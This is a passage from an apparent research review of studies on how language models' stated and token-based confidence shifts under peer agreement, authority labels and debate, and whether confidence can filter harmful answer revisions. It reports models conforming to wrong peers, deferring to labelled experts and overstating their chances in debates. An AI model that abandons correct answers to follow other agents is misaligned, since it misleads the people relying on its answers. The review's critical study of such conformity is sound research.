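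Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker evidence for the same correct answer, such as a reputable source and an anonymous online post, or a controlled experiment and a witness's observation. Stronger evidence produced higher stated confidence (p = 0.015) and higher sampled confidence (p = 0.038), but token-probability confidence didn't reliably rise with the strength of the evidence. In the tests of stated confidence, both models were less accurate with the reputable source than with the anonymous one, although both passages contained the right answer. A model may therefore state higher confidence because a source sounds reliable, without making better use of what the source says.

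### Debates in which the chances must sum to 100%

A coherence test can also compare two models' confidence. If exactly one side of a debate can win, the two sides' chances of winning must sum to 100%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* applies this test to 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory after each of its speeches.

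The models' average stated chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before they had seen any opposing argument, and 83.3% by the end. The two sides' chances summed to about 146% at first and 167% at the end. Only one side could win each debate, so any rise in one side's chance should have been matched by an equal fall in the other's, and the average should have been 50% throughout. Both sides tended to become more confident as they read each other's arguments.

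In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended by putting their own chance of winning at 75% or more. The study calls this mathematically impossible, which is a little too strong for a single debate. Each model wrote its last speech without seeing the opponent's, so two reasonable debaters could each have information that favoured their own side. Over many debates, such differences should cancel out and leave an average of about 50%, but the average was 83.3%.

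This test is valuable because it doesn't require deciding who won. The researchers tried a jury of AI judges, but the judges sometimes reached different verdicts on the same debate. The sum shows that the two sides together are overconfident by 67 points, but not how much each side contributes. The bets may also partly measure a model's willingness to bet on itself, since the prompt asked models to think of them as amounts of money.

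Models' confidence was more moderate when the prompt made them think about losing. When told to consider why the opponent might win, they raised their average confidence only from 67.0% to 70.1%. When told that each side had exactly a 50% chance of winning, they still raised it by 7 points, but no debate ended with both sides above 75%.

A study of peer influence can use the same constraint when two agents disagree on a question with one right answer. If one agent is 80% confident in B and the other is 80% confident in D, at least one of them is overconfident or lacks information that the other has. After they read each other's answers and reasons, they share more information, so the sum of the first agent's confidence in B and the second's confidence in D should usually fall. If both agents instead become more confident in their own answers across many questions, the researcher can tell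 that they are updating badly as a pair without knowing how reliable either one is.

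## What happens to confidence after peer agreement and authority labels

Peers who all give the same answer can change most of a small model's answers while barely changing the confidence it states. The fullest evidence comes from a two-round experiment by Qu and colleagues, who gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from seven datasets and covered science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and logic puzzles.

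In the mixed condition, three of the six simulated peers gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. In the unanimous conditions, all six gave either the right answer or the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision from 15.6% to 62.9%, and unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision from 32.7% to 51.5%.

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
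|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

The four models behaved very differently, which the averages don't show. Qwen adopted almost any answer that six peers agreed on, while Gemma kept most of its answers, right or wrong. Mistral abandoned more than half of its right answers even when the peers disagreed. Unanimous peers increased its beneficial revisions more than its harmful ones.

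### Ratings after a switch

When these models changed an answer, they usually reported slightly lower confidence in the new answer than in the old one. The table gives the average change in confidence on the ten-point scale, counting only answers that changed.

| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, all wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.70 | −0.94 | −0.32 | −0.20 |
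| Mistral 7B | −0.57 | −0.97 | +0.28 | −1.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.40 | +0.03 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| All four | −0.39 | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.45 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are slightly less confident after following unanimous peers than after switching under mixed ones, so agreement can change an answer without making the model more certain of it. The ratings show that certainty rarely rose, but they give little support to the comparison between unanimous and mixed peers. For harmful revisions, the difference is 0.07 of a step, equivalent to the models rating one answer in 14 a single step lower.

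For beneficial revisions, the difference is 0.23, and all of it comes from Mistral. The other three models showed the opposite of the reported pattern. They lost less confidence when the peers were unanimous (a simple average of −0.14) than when the peers were mixed (−0.36).

Each model's share of the average also differs between conditions. Qwen changed only 4.1% of its right answers when the peers were mixed but 95.5% when they were all wrong, so it presumably counts for much more in the unanimous average. The change in shares alone could produce a difference of a few hundredths between the averages.

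### When every peer is unsure

In a separate test, Qu and colleagues varied how many of the six peers named an option. Half of the peers who named one were right and half were wrong, while the other peers said things like "I cannot decide". Confidence fell most when no peer gave an answer.

| Peers who named an option | Answers changed | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | −2.93 |
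| 2 | 31.2% | −0.90 |
| 4 | 31.5% | −0.54 |
| 6 | 34.9% | −0.33 |

With six unsure peers, the average rating fell by almost three steps, enough to take an 8 down to about 5, which the prompt defines as an answer that could easily be wrong. Yet the models changed fewer answers here than in any other row, so a fall in stated confidence doesn't always mean that a model is closer to switching.

The model could reasonably take the peers' doubt as a sign that the question is hard, since a question that six people can't answer is more likely than most to be too hard for a seventh. It could also easily copy their tone, since the prompt describes low ratings in words similar to theirs.

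Neither explanation fits the rest of the table well. When two peers gave conflicting answers and four were unsure, the fall was smaller, at 0.90, even though the question seemed hardly any easier and most of the messages still expressed doubt.

Confidence might fall because the model imitates the peers' doubt or because it treats that doubt as evidence that the question is hard. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show the model the same six unsure peers after a question it can check for itself, such as a simple sum. The peers' doubt would then be weak evidence of difficulty, so a large fall in confidence would suggest imitation. Replacing the expressions of doubt with "No answer given" would remove the tone but keep some of the evidence that the question is hard.

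The test also showed that Mistral changed 44.3% of its answers and Llama 44.0% when nobody had proposed an alternative. Much of their revision in the other conditions may come from the same instability, which Qu and colleagues could not measure because they never repeated a question without proposing an alternative.

Some evidence suggests that newer models do more than copy doubt. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, role-play real survey participants. Each model rated its confidence in a scientific or religious belief from 1 to 7. It then predicted what its rating would be after a trusted expert who shared the belief said "It's unknown" about the mechanism behind it.

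Confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 0.61 to 1.24 points, depending on the model, and confidence in religious beliefs fell by 0.12 to 0.63. When the expert said "It's a mystery" instead, scientific confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points and religious confidence barely changed. When Guan asked three of the models for a second rating without mentioning an expert, the average changes were between −0.13 and +0.11.

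If the models had only copied the expert's tone, the same words should have lowered both kinds of confidence by similar amounts, so the subject of the belief evidently mattered. But the models were role-playing and predicting a reaction, and they may have reproduced a familiar attitude to science and religion without weighing the expert's admission as evidence. Guan's models are also much more capable than those of Qu and colleagues, so the fall of 2.93 could still be imitation.

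### Authority labels and the size of the group

Qu and colleagues tested authority labels by adding a role such as "team leader" or "senior expert" after a peer's name. Labelling one of the six peers had a small effect. It raised harmful revision from 62.9% to 65.0% when all the peers were wrong, and beneficial revision from 51.5% to 54.0% when they were all right. The largest change was in the mixed condition, where harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 20.6%.

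The effect seems much stronger in a further test. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, the share of cases in which the model switched to their answer rose by about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that models follow authority regardless of correctness.

However, the unlabelled peers always gave the opposing answer, so increasing the number of labelled peers from one to five also increased support for their answer from one peer in six to five in six. Much of the rise might have happened without any labels. To isolate the labels' effect, a researcher would need to run the same splits without labels and compare the results at each split.

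The confidence ratings from this test have the same problem. The table gives the average changes when the model's first answer was right.

| Labelled peers | They support the model's right answer | They support a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.59 | −0.27 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| 3 | −0.46 | −0.60 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| 5 | −0.04 | −0.54 |

When labelled peers agreed with a right answer, the average confidence rating fell no matter how many of them there were, but it fell less when there were more. Qu and colleagues describe this as confidence increasing with the number of labelled peers. As that number rose, the number of ordinary peers opposing the answer also fell from five to one.

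The support of five labelled peers may have raised confidence even though the final change was −0.04. For example, if rating an answer a second time lowers the rating by 0.3 even without peers, then the peers' support raised it by 0.26. We can't tell whether this happened, because the study has no control for confidence in which the model rates an answer twice without seeing peers, and ratings that start at 10 can't rise.

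In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied the source of advice while keeping the advice the same. They gave 900 yes-or-no questions to Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. An added sentence attributed a single answer to one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models. That answer was right half the time for each type of source. The group sizes were also the same for each type, so they can't explain differences between types.

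When nine sources gave a wrong answer, the models followed experts far more often than other language models:

| Questions | Followed nine experts | Followed nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models, within two percentage points. These rates overstate the influence of every source because they include questions that the models would have got wrong without advice. The gap between experts and the other sources doesn't depend on including those questions.

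Bajaj and Tiganj also gave the tested models conflicting answers from one human and one language model, so each answer had a single supporter. The tested models rarely changed the answer they had given without advice. When they did, they switched to the expert's answer in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the question set, but to a friend's answer in only 28% to 40%. This is much better evidence of an authority effect than the 30-point rise.

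Only Llama 3.3 70B provided token probabilities. On reading comprehension, nine sources who opposed the right answer shifted its log-odds towards their answer by 7.97 if they were experts, 3.70 if they were language models and 2.31 if they were friends. Nine sources can together provide enough evidence to justify shifts this large. If they answered independently, the shifts would be correct for experts who are right 71% of the time, language models that are right 60% of the time and friends who are right 56% of the time, and none of those assumptions is unreasonable.

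The experts in the experiment were right only half the time, but the prompt did not reveal this. The results therefore show that the label changes how much weight the model gives an answer, but not that the model gives experts too much weight. The probabilities were also not temperature-scaled. With the temperature of 3.3 that Kumaran and colleagues used for Gemma 3 12B, the shift of 7.97 would shrink to 2.4.

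The expert label had a much larger effect here than the "professor" label did for Batra and colleagues, who found almost no effect in two of their three models. This may be partly because a domain expert is supposed to know the subject of the question, while a professor may teach something else.

Guan similarly found that models tended to rate a statement as more credible when its wording suited its source. 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt format rated vague New-Age statements as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a physicist. After Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, leaving them just as meaningless, 10 of the 12 favoured the physicist.

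Unlike an expert label, a confident tone made peers less persuasive in Hussain and Nielbo's (2026) *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, which tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Four peers who plainly stated the same wrong answer overturned 22.8% of the models' right answers on a broad set of exam questions. The figure was 18.6% when the peers expressed high certainty, and certainty also reduced their influence on the two harder question sets. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat asserted confidence as a sign that an answer is unreliable. The wording could also have contributed, since they tested only one way of sounding certain.

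### Token probabilities after a switch

Hu and Qu used the same question pool as Qu and colleagues, and their six models included all four from that study. In harmful revisions, the model's initial right answer had an average probability of 0.90, and the wrong answer it switched to had 0.92. The probability of the asserted option started at 0.06 and rose by 0.79. Hu and Qu describe these models as confidently wrong, while Qu and colleagues describe models that switch without becoming more certain.

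The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem. "Confidently wrong" refers to the level of confidence after the switch, and "no more certain" refers to the change in confidence. A model that rates its old answer 9 and its new answer 8.5 fits both. The token probabilities rose by only 0.02 when measured as Qu and colleagues do, by comparing confidence in the new answer with confidence in the old one. The 0.79 figure tracks confidence in the asserted option throughout, which Qu and colleagues' ratings can't do.

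Stated and token-based confidence can also differ for the same switch. Six lines asserting D can make the model more likely to write D even if it is no better able to judge whether D is right. Its stated confidence may stay close to its first rating, which is still in the conversation. If the peers express doubt, the rating may fall without any other answer becoming more likely.

The high token probabilities may partly reflect overconfidence, since Hu and Qu didn't calibrate them. If these models needed the same temperature of 3.3, and only two options were in contention, 0.90 would become 0.66 and 0.92 would become 0.68. The model would still have switched to a wrong answer, but it would hardly be confident. Hu and Qu point out that rescaling never restores the original answer, but this doesn't show that the model's confidence was really 92%, because no temperature could restore it.

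Hu and Qu's prompt also asked for a rating from 1 to 10, but they used it only to check the format of the replies. Analysing those ratings would show directly whether stated confidence falls in cases where the token probabilities stay high.

Stated confidence can also rise after a wrong answer from a peer. In an exploratory analysis, *The Civilization Framework* (2026) compared agents that had limited means of checking their work. Without another agent's answer, they stated an average confidence of 45.5% and were right 32.5% of the time. When they first saw another agent's wrong answer, they stated an average of 69.2% and were right 34.0% of the time. These agents' confidence started low and had room to rise, whereas small models usually start near the top of the scale. The analysis compared conditions and did not track how a model's confidence changed from one answer to the next.

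### Frontier models and plausible answers

In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested whether leading models conform more readily to some answers than to others. They first had each of six models freely fill the blank in a sentence 100 times, and recorded the words it wrote in at least 5% of these runs. They also had another model suggest words that the tested model had never written. These words were close, somewhat similar or very different in meaning to the word it wrote most often.

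The models then chose between words with and without seeing the answers of simulated participants. The table shows how much more often they chose the participants' word over their own favourite when they saw that ten participants had chosen it.

| Word that the participants chose | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Another word that the model often wrote | 49 points |
| An unused word with a close meaning | 30 points |
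| An unused word with a somewhat similar meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For words that the model often wrote itself, a single participant produced a rise of 22 points. The rise was larger with five participants but changed little between five and ten. With ten participants, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though each figure is based on only eight questions.

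One sentence described how a student felt on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when it answered without seeing other participants' choices. It chose "anxiety" in 96% of runs after five participants had chosen it, and in 68% after ten. It never chose "excitement", no matter how many participants had chosen it.

Most of these shifts aren't errors. "Dread" and "anxiety" both fit the sentence, so there is little reason to insist on either, and other people's choices are reasonable evidence about which word is more natural. The experiment shows that frontier models switch easily between acceptable answers, but not how often they would switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

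The participants may have affected distant words even though no shift towards them was observed. Suppose a word starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the participants raise its log-odds by 4. Its probability becomes about 0.5%, so it probably won't appear in 100 runs. The same rise in log-odds takes a word from 25% to 95%. Part of the difference between plausible and distant answers therefore comes from their starting probabilities, and repeated sampling can't show how much.

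Token probabilities can detect smaller shifts. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) used them for seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.7 Max. The models rated moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two steps away, the average rating moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards it. When it was at least four steps away, the rating moved 7% to 24% of the distance.

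At these larger distances, the models lost confidence in their original position but gave almost no extra probability to the exact position the argument supported. Counting how often the models adopted that position would have shown no effect. On a small set of two-sided factual questions, distance had no reliable effect in three of the four models that Wang and Koch tested, so the pattern may be specific to matters of judgement.

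Few researchers have measured current frontier models' stated confidence before and after showing them peer answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou sampled answers instead, and Wang and Koch relied mostly on token probabilities. Guan collected stated confidence, but the study's OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, are more than a year old, and its only source was an expert who gave no answer.

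Hao and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's stated confidence, but it averaged 99.5% for right answers and 97.2% for wrong ones, so it could hardly rise. We therefore don't know whether the small falls in Qu and colleagues' ratings would also appear in models such as GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether wrong peers have more influence than right ones

Qu and colleagues' main conclusion is that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Harmful revision rose by 47.3 points when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, while beneficial revision rose by 18.8 points when they unanimously gave the right one. In their regression, the odds of harmful revision rose by a factor of 28.5 and the odds of beneficial revision by a factor of 5.2.

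Both comparisons start from the mixed condition, which already favors the right answer, since three peers support it and no wrong answer has more than one supporter. Moving to six right peers adds three supporters to the right answer, while moving to six wrong peers adds at least five to one wrong answer and takes all three away from the right one. We would expect the second move to have a larger effect because it changes the peers' support more. Qwen followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%). Its rate of harmful revision rose more only because it started at 4.1%, while its rate of revision to the right answer started at 55.6%.

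Hu and Qu's results include a control in which the model is asked again and neither answer has any supporters. The table gives the increase over that control when all six lines assert the same answer.

| Source of the assertion | Increase in harmful revision | Increase in beneficial revision |
|---|---|---|
| No speaker | 56.2 points | 55.5 points |
| Numbered people | 47.1 points | 47.9 points |
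| Named people in conversation | 56.5 points | 55.8 points |
| Expert panel | 69.1 points | 70.8 points |

The increases are almost equal for every source. Hu and Qu asserted the wrong option that the model had found most plausible, which should slightly favour harmful revision. When they chose the wrong option at random, the rate of harmful revision with no speaker fell from 66.5% to 60.7%.

A follow-up analysis by Qu and colleagues also suggests that whether the peers were right made little difference. When the model's first answer was wrong, it switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time if they agreed on a wrong option and 52.7% of the time if they agreed on the right one. The 56.8% figure may be too low, because a randomly chosen wrong option will sometimes match the model's first answer.

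Hao and colleagues found that in groups of real GPT-4o agents, peers with the right answer had more influence than peers with a wrong one. They looked at agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. After seeing the other agents' answers, 20.1% of those that were right switched to a wrong answer, and 19.3% of those that were wrong switched to the right one. But about half of the wrong agents had no peer with the right answer. Among those that had at least one, 37.9% switched to the right answer.

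That comparison isn't fair either, because the wrong agents also had fewer peers who shared their answer. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents with equal support:

| Peers who shared the agent's first answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 of 4 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
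| 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

With each level of support weighted equally in both groups, beneficial adoption was 33.1% and harmful adoption 24.4%, a difference of 8.75 points. In the last row, a single peer who disagreed with everyone else was three times as persuasive when right as when wrong. The agents saw answers without reasons in this condition, so GPT-4o's own knowledge of the question presumably explains why correct answers were more persuasive.

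When no peer shares the agent's answer, the order reverses, and right agents adopt a wrong answer more often than wrong agents adopt the right one. The gap of 8.3 points could be chance, but it widened when agents could also read their peers' reasoning, with 95.9% of right agents adopting a wrong answer and 75.8% of wrong agents adopting the right one. Part of this may come from how the study counts, because a right agent can adopt any of the wrong answers its peers gave, while a wrong agent counts as corrected only if it picks the right one. Questions that one agent gets right and all four of its copies get wrong are also probably unusually misleading.

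The choice of questions can make the imbalance look enormous. Hao and colleagues took agents that had answered wrongly on questions that divided the group and showed them three right peers out of four. Of these agents, 89.2% ended with the right answer. In another test, agents that had answered correctly saw three wrong peers out of four, and only 5.1% abandoned their answer. But the second test used a much broader set of questions, including many that GPT-4o found easy, so the two figures can't be compared as measures of how persuasive right and wrong peers are.

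A model that is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones should give up the wrong ones more readily, as GPT-4o did in most of these comparisons. Equal influence on right and wrong answers would therefore not be a good result. The near-equal increases in Hu and Qu's small models suggest that those models made little use of relevant information from their training.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at judging when to accept its peers' answers. Across Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, the more accurate ones tended to keep more of their right answers when four peers were wrong (a correlation of 0.67 on the broad exam questions), but they also tended to accept fewer corrections when four peers were right (−0.42). They may be less willing to change their answers in general, or they may have firm misconceptions about the questions they get wrong.

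## Whether confidence can separate corrections from new errors

Developers who let agents read one another's answers want to keep the revisions that correct a mistake and reject those that introduce one. In real use nobody knows the right answer, so developers need another signal, and the model's own confidence is the obvious candidate. Initial confidence might predict which answers a model will give up, but it is harder to establish whether it also predicts which of those answers were correct.

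### Whether confident models yield less

The idea that a model's initial confidence predicts whether it will yield goes back to *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They tested four small open-weight models, using only factual questions that the model had answered correctly alone. Each model answered last in a conversation where one to nine participants had all given the same wrong answer. Initial confidence was higher on questions where the models never yielded than on those where they yielded at least once (p < 0.001). Confidence was measured by token probabilities on exam questions and by agreement between repeated samples on trivia, and both showed this difference. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects.

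A statistically significant difference in confidence can still be too small to predict whether a model will abandon a particular answer. Hu and Qu tested how well initial confidence predicted which right answers a model would abandon. Across their combinations of model and question set, the median AUROC was 0.62, with a range from below chance to about 0.9. After seeing six unattributed lines, models abandoned 77.3% of the right answers that started below 90% confidence, but also 52% to 70% of those that started above 99%.

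Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was almost as confident in the answers it later changed to match a peer's as in the answers it never changed. Its average stated confidence was 96.7% for the changed answers and 97.4% for the unchanged ones. The average token probabilities were 85.8% and 88.6%, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. In another of their tests, however, GPT-4o's initial confidence was 1.33 standard deviations lower for the correct answers it abandoned than for the correct answers it kept.

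The two tests used very different cases. The first covered only questions on which the agents disagreed, and included both right and wrong first answers. The second was the much broader test described earlier, in which about 14,000 right answers each faced the same three-to-one majority. Confidence can predict more when questions vary widely in difficulty and the pressure stays the same.

When peer pressure varies, it can predict harmful revisions far better than confidence does. Among correct answers that a model had kept when asked again without peers, four features describing the peers' answers predicted harmful revision with an AUROC of 0.79. Four other features, including confidence, reached 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

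How well confidence separates corrections from new errors also depends on how it is measured and on the model. GPT-4o's stated confidence was saturated, so it could hardly distinguish one case from another. Some models follow almost any assertion. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, abandoned 91.8% of its right answers in Hu and Qu's no-source condition. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 12B in the latitude experiment almost always switched when its confidence was below a certain level and rarely when it was above.

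Confidence estimated from repeated samples has similar limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that mild interference from the context could make models wrong about facts they had previously stated with perfect consistency.

Measuring confidence repeatedly might give earlier warning of a switch. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked a model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 5 while a persuader argued with it over several rounds. In the cases where the model eventually switched, its confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell in each round before the switch. These results cover only cases that ended in a switch, so a developer would also need to know how often confidence falls without one.

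### Whether models defend confident answers more often

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* defines a model as belief-consistent if, on average, it doesn't defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model can meet this definition whether it is stubborn or deferential overall.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, measured this property in seven models. They challenged each answer with a remark such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether the model kept its answer. Their score is +1 if the share of answers kept always rises with confidence and −1 if it always falls. The table gives the scores for token-probability confidence on four sets of questions.

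| Model | Average score | Lowest score on any set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.879 | 0.758 |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.563 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.436 | −0.168 |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | −0.467 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | −0.891 |

Llama's −0.891 came from short factual questions, where it was more likely to give up an answer when its confidence was higher. With sampled confidence, it scored +0.636 on the same questions, so the result depends heavily on how confidence is measured.

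GPT-4o's high score is compatible with the small gap that Hao and colleagues found. The score measures only the order of the rates, so a model that kept 50% of its least confident answers and 55% of its most confident ones could score +1. Confidence would then be nearly useless for predicting whether the model keeps any one answer. The challenge also came from a user, who may influence a model differently from a group of peers.

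### Why spotting a harmful revision means knowing the first answer was right

Even a perfect prediction of when a model will yield wouldn't show whether yielding is a mistake. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why this is hard to determine. A revision is harmful only if the first answer was right. Any signal available in use, whether stated confidence, token probabilities or activations, can therefore identify harmful revisions only as well as it can identify which of the revised answers were originally right.

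Hu tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about school science and common misconceptions. Hu also co-wrote the two studies of small models that provide much of the evidence above. After its first answer, each model read a short summary of how many peers had chosen a different option. The summary sometimes included the peers' average confidence but never an argument. The table compares how well the best signal separated right from wrong first answers with how well it separated harmful from beneficial revisions.

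| Model and questions | AUROC, right or wrong first answer | AUROC, harmful or beneficial revision | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 0.89 | 0.86 | 143 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, misconceptions | 0.68 | 0.66 | 130 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 0.75 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 0.66 | 0.57 | 111 |
| Mistral 7B, science | 0.67 | 0.67 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B, misconceptions | 0.64 | 0.61 | 79 |
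| Gemma 2 9B, science | 0.72 | 0.86 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B, misconceptions | 0.71 | 0.68 | 53 |

The first column is a good guide to what a filter can achieve, but it isn't a strict limit, although Hu calls its range of 0.64 to 0.89 a ceiling. On science questions, Gemma's 0.86 for revised answers is well above its 0.72 for all answers. This difference could be chance, since there were only 35 revisions. Even if it is real, it doesn't refute the argument, which concerns only revised answers, while the first column covers all of them.

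More elaborate signals did little better. A classifier trained on activations reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83. Combining stated confidence with two measures from token probabilities lowered the AUROC by 0.05 on average, though with only 120 questions per test, the combined model may have overfitted. Larger models didn't help much either. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.81 on science and 0.67 on misconceptions. Small reasoning models scored 0.64 to 0.73, and *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a lower figure, 0.57, for how well reasoning models' confidence predicted correctness. None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026, whose confidence may be a better guide to their mistakes.

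The model's explanations didn't show whether its revisions were harmful or beneficial. Hu trained a simple word-count classifier to tell the two apart from the explanations Qwen2.5 7B gave for 452 revisions, and its AUROC was 0.46, no better than chance. Such a classifier can't check an argument, so a more capable reader might find more in the same text. But the explanations rarely mention what changed the model's answer. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify harmful revisions made after unattributed assertions, 95.0% of the replies gave reasons from the question's content, and 2.9% cited other people although the prompt contained none.

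Peers' answers could also show whether the first answer was right. They can't in Hu's design, because the peers always disagree with the model. Support for the first answer varied in the real GPT-4o groups that Hao and colleagues studied, but it hardly helped separate corrections from new errors. We can calculate an AUROC of only 0.54 from their counts of each at every level of support. Five copies of one model may share too many mistakes for their agreement to reveal much.

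### What an imperfect filter can achieve

Hu built a filter to block revisions when the first answer seemed likely to be right. It blocked about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too, and did no better than a plain confidence threshold.

The AUROC determines this trade-off if confidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong first answers. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful revisions would then also block 87% of beneficial ones at an AUROC of 0.64, 76% at 0.75 and 46% at 0.89.

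"No brake" is too strong, because even a weak filter can be worth having when corrections and new errors are about equally common. If a developer doesn't insist on catching 95% of new errors, a filter with an AUROC of 0.75 could block 68% of them and 32% of corrections. With 100 of each, accepting every revision leaves accuracy unchanged, while the filter lets through 68 corrections and 32 new errors, a net gain of 36 right answers.

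Filtering revisions by confidence adds much less when most of them are harmful or most are beneficial. Qwen2.5 7B made 333 harmful revisions and 119 beneficial ones, so rejecting all 452 would leave 214 more right answers than accepting them all. Under the same assumptions, a filter with an AUROC of 0.75 would increase that gain only to about 226, so nearly all the benefit would come from ignoring the peers.

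Keeping a model's high-confidence answers can also preserve mistakes. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. A rule against changing such confident answers would have blocked all of those corrections. Whether the rule would do more harm than good depends on how many confident right answers it would keep from being changed to wrong ones.

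Hu also tried to make models rely more on their own judgement by adding a direction associated with correctness to their activations. At moderate strengths, harmful and beneficial revisions changed by similar amounts, within 5 points of each other, in the two models with enough data. At the highest strength, harmful revisions in Qwen2.5 3B fell by 63 points and beneficial ones by 30. This effect is partly selective, but Hu doesn't count it as a usable filter because it loses so many corrections. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable effect.

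### Changes from one wrong answer to another

Hu's definition counts every revision of a wrong first answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong. The appendix has no third category for the 452 revisions and no separate count of changes from one wrong answer to another.

Of the 960 cases in which GPT-4o kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's, Hao and colleagues counted 295 new errors, 349 corrections and 316 changes from one wrong answer to another. Hu's definition would count the last group, 33% of the total, as beneficial along with the corrections, so 48% of the "beneficial" revisions would still end in a wrong answer.

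Blocking harmful revisions still requires knowing which first answers were right, and a change between wrong answers doesn't affect accuracy. But separating new errors from corrections is no longer the same task as judging the first answer. A checker that always identified whether the new answer was right, but had no information about the old one, would perfectly separate the 295 new errors from the 349 corrections. Its AUROC for identifying right first answers would be only 0.76, because it couldn't distinguish the new errors from the 316 changes between wrong answers.

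The expected gain from accepting a revision is the probability that the new answer is right minus the probability that the old one was. A filter that decides which revisions to accept should therefore assess both answers. The model's confidence after the exposure is a poor guide to whether the new answer is right, since Hu and Qu found that models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92.

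### Prompts that ask for reasoning or reflection

A developer might instead prompt the model to think harder before changing its answer. Qu and colleagues tried two such prompts and combined the results from the conditions with and without an authority label. The first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both rounds. When all six peers were wrong, it reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to correct a wrong answer, even when all six peers were right. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation and supports its first answer, whether or not that answer is right.

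The second prompt asked the models to reconsider after they had seen the peers' answers and answered again. Harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 41.2% and beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4%. These are relative falls of 36% and 37%, so the prompt reduced both kinds of revision almost equally. The models often just returned to their first answer.

Hao and colleagues used a model without access to the right answers to predict how likely GPT-4o was to adopt a peer's answer. In the 20% of cases with the highest predicted likelihood, they told GPT-4o to change its answer only if it could find a concrete reason. Changes from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 points, changes from wrong to right by 2.1 and changes between wrong answers by 5.5. The instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy.

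The same instruction worked much better when the researchers used the answer key to apply it only to correct answers at high risk, raising accuracy in that group by 14.6 points. Any instruction that discourages change will help if every first answer is correct, so the gain came from using the answer key to select those answers.

### How groups reach a confident wrong consensus

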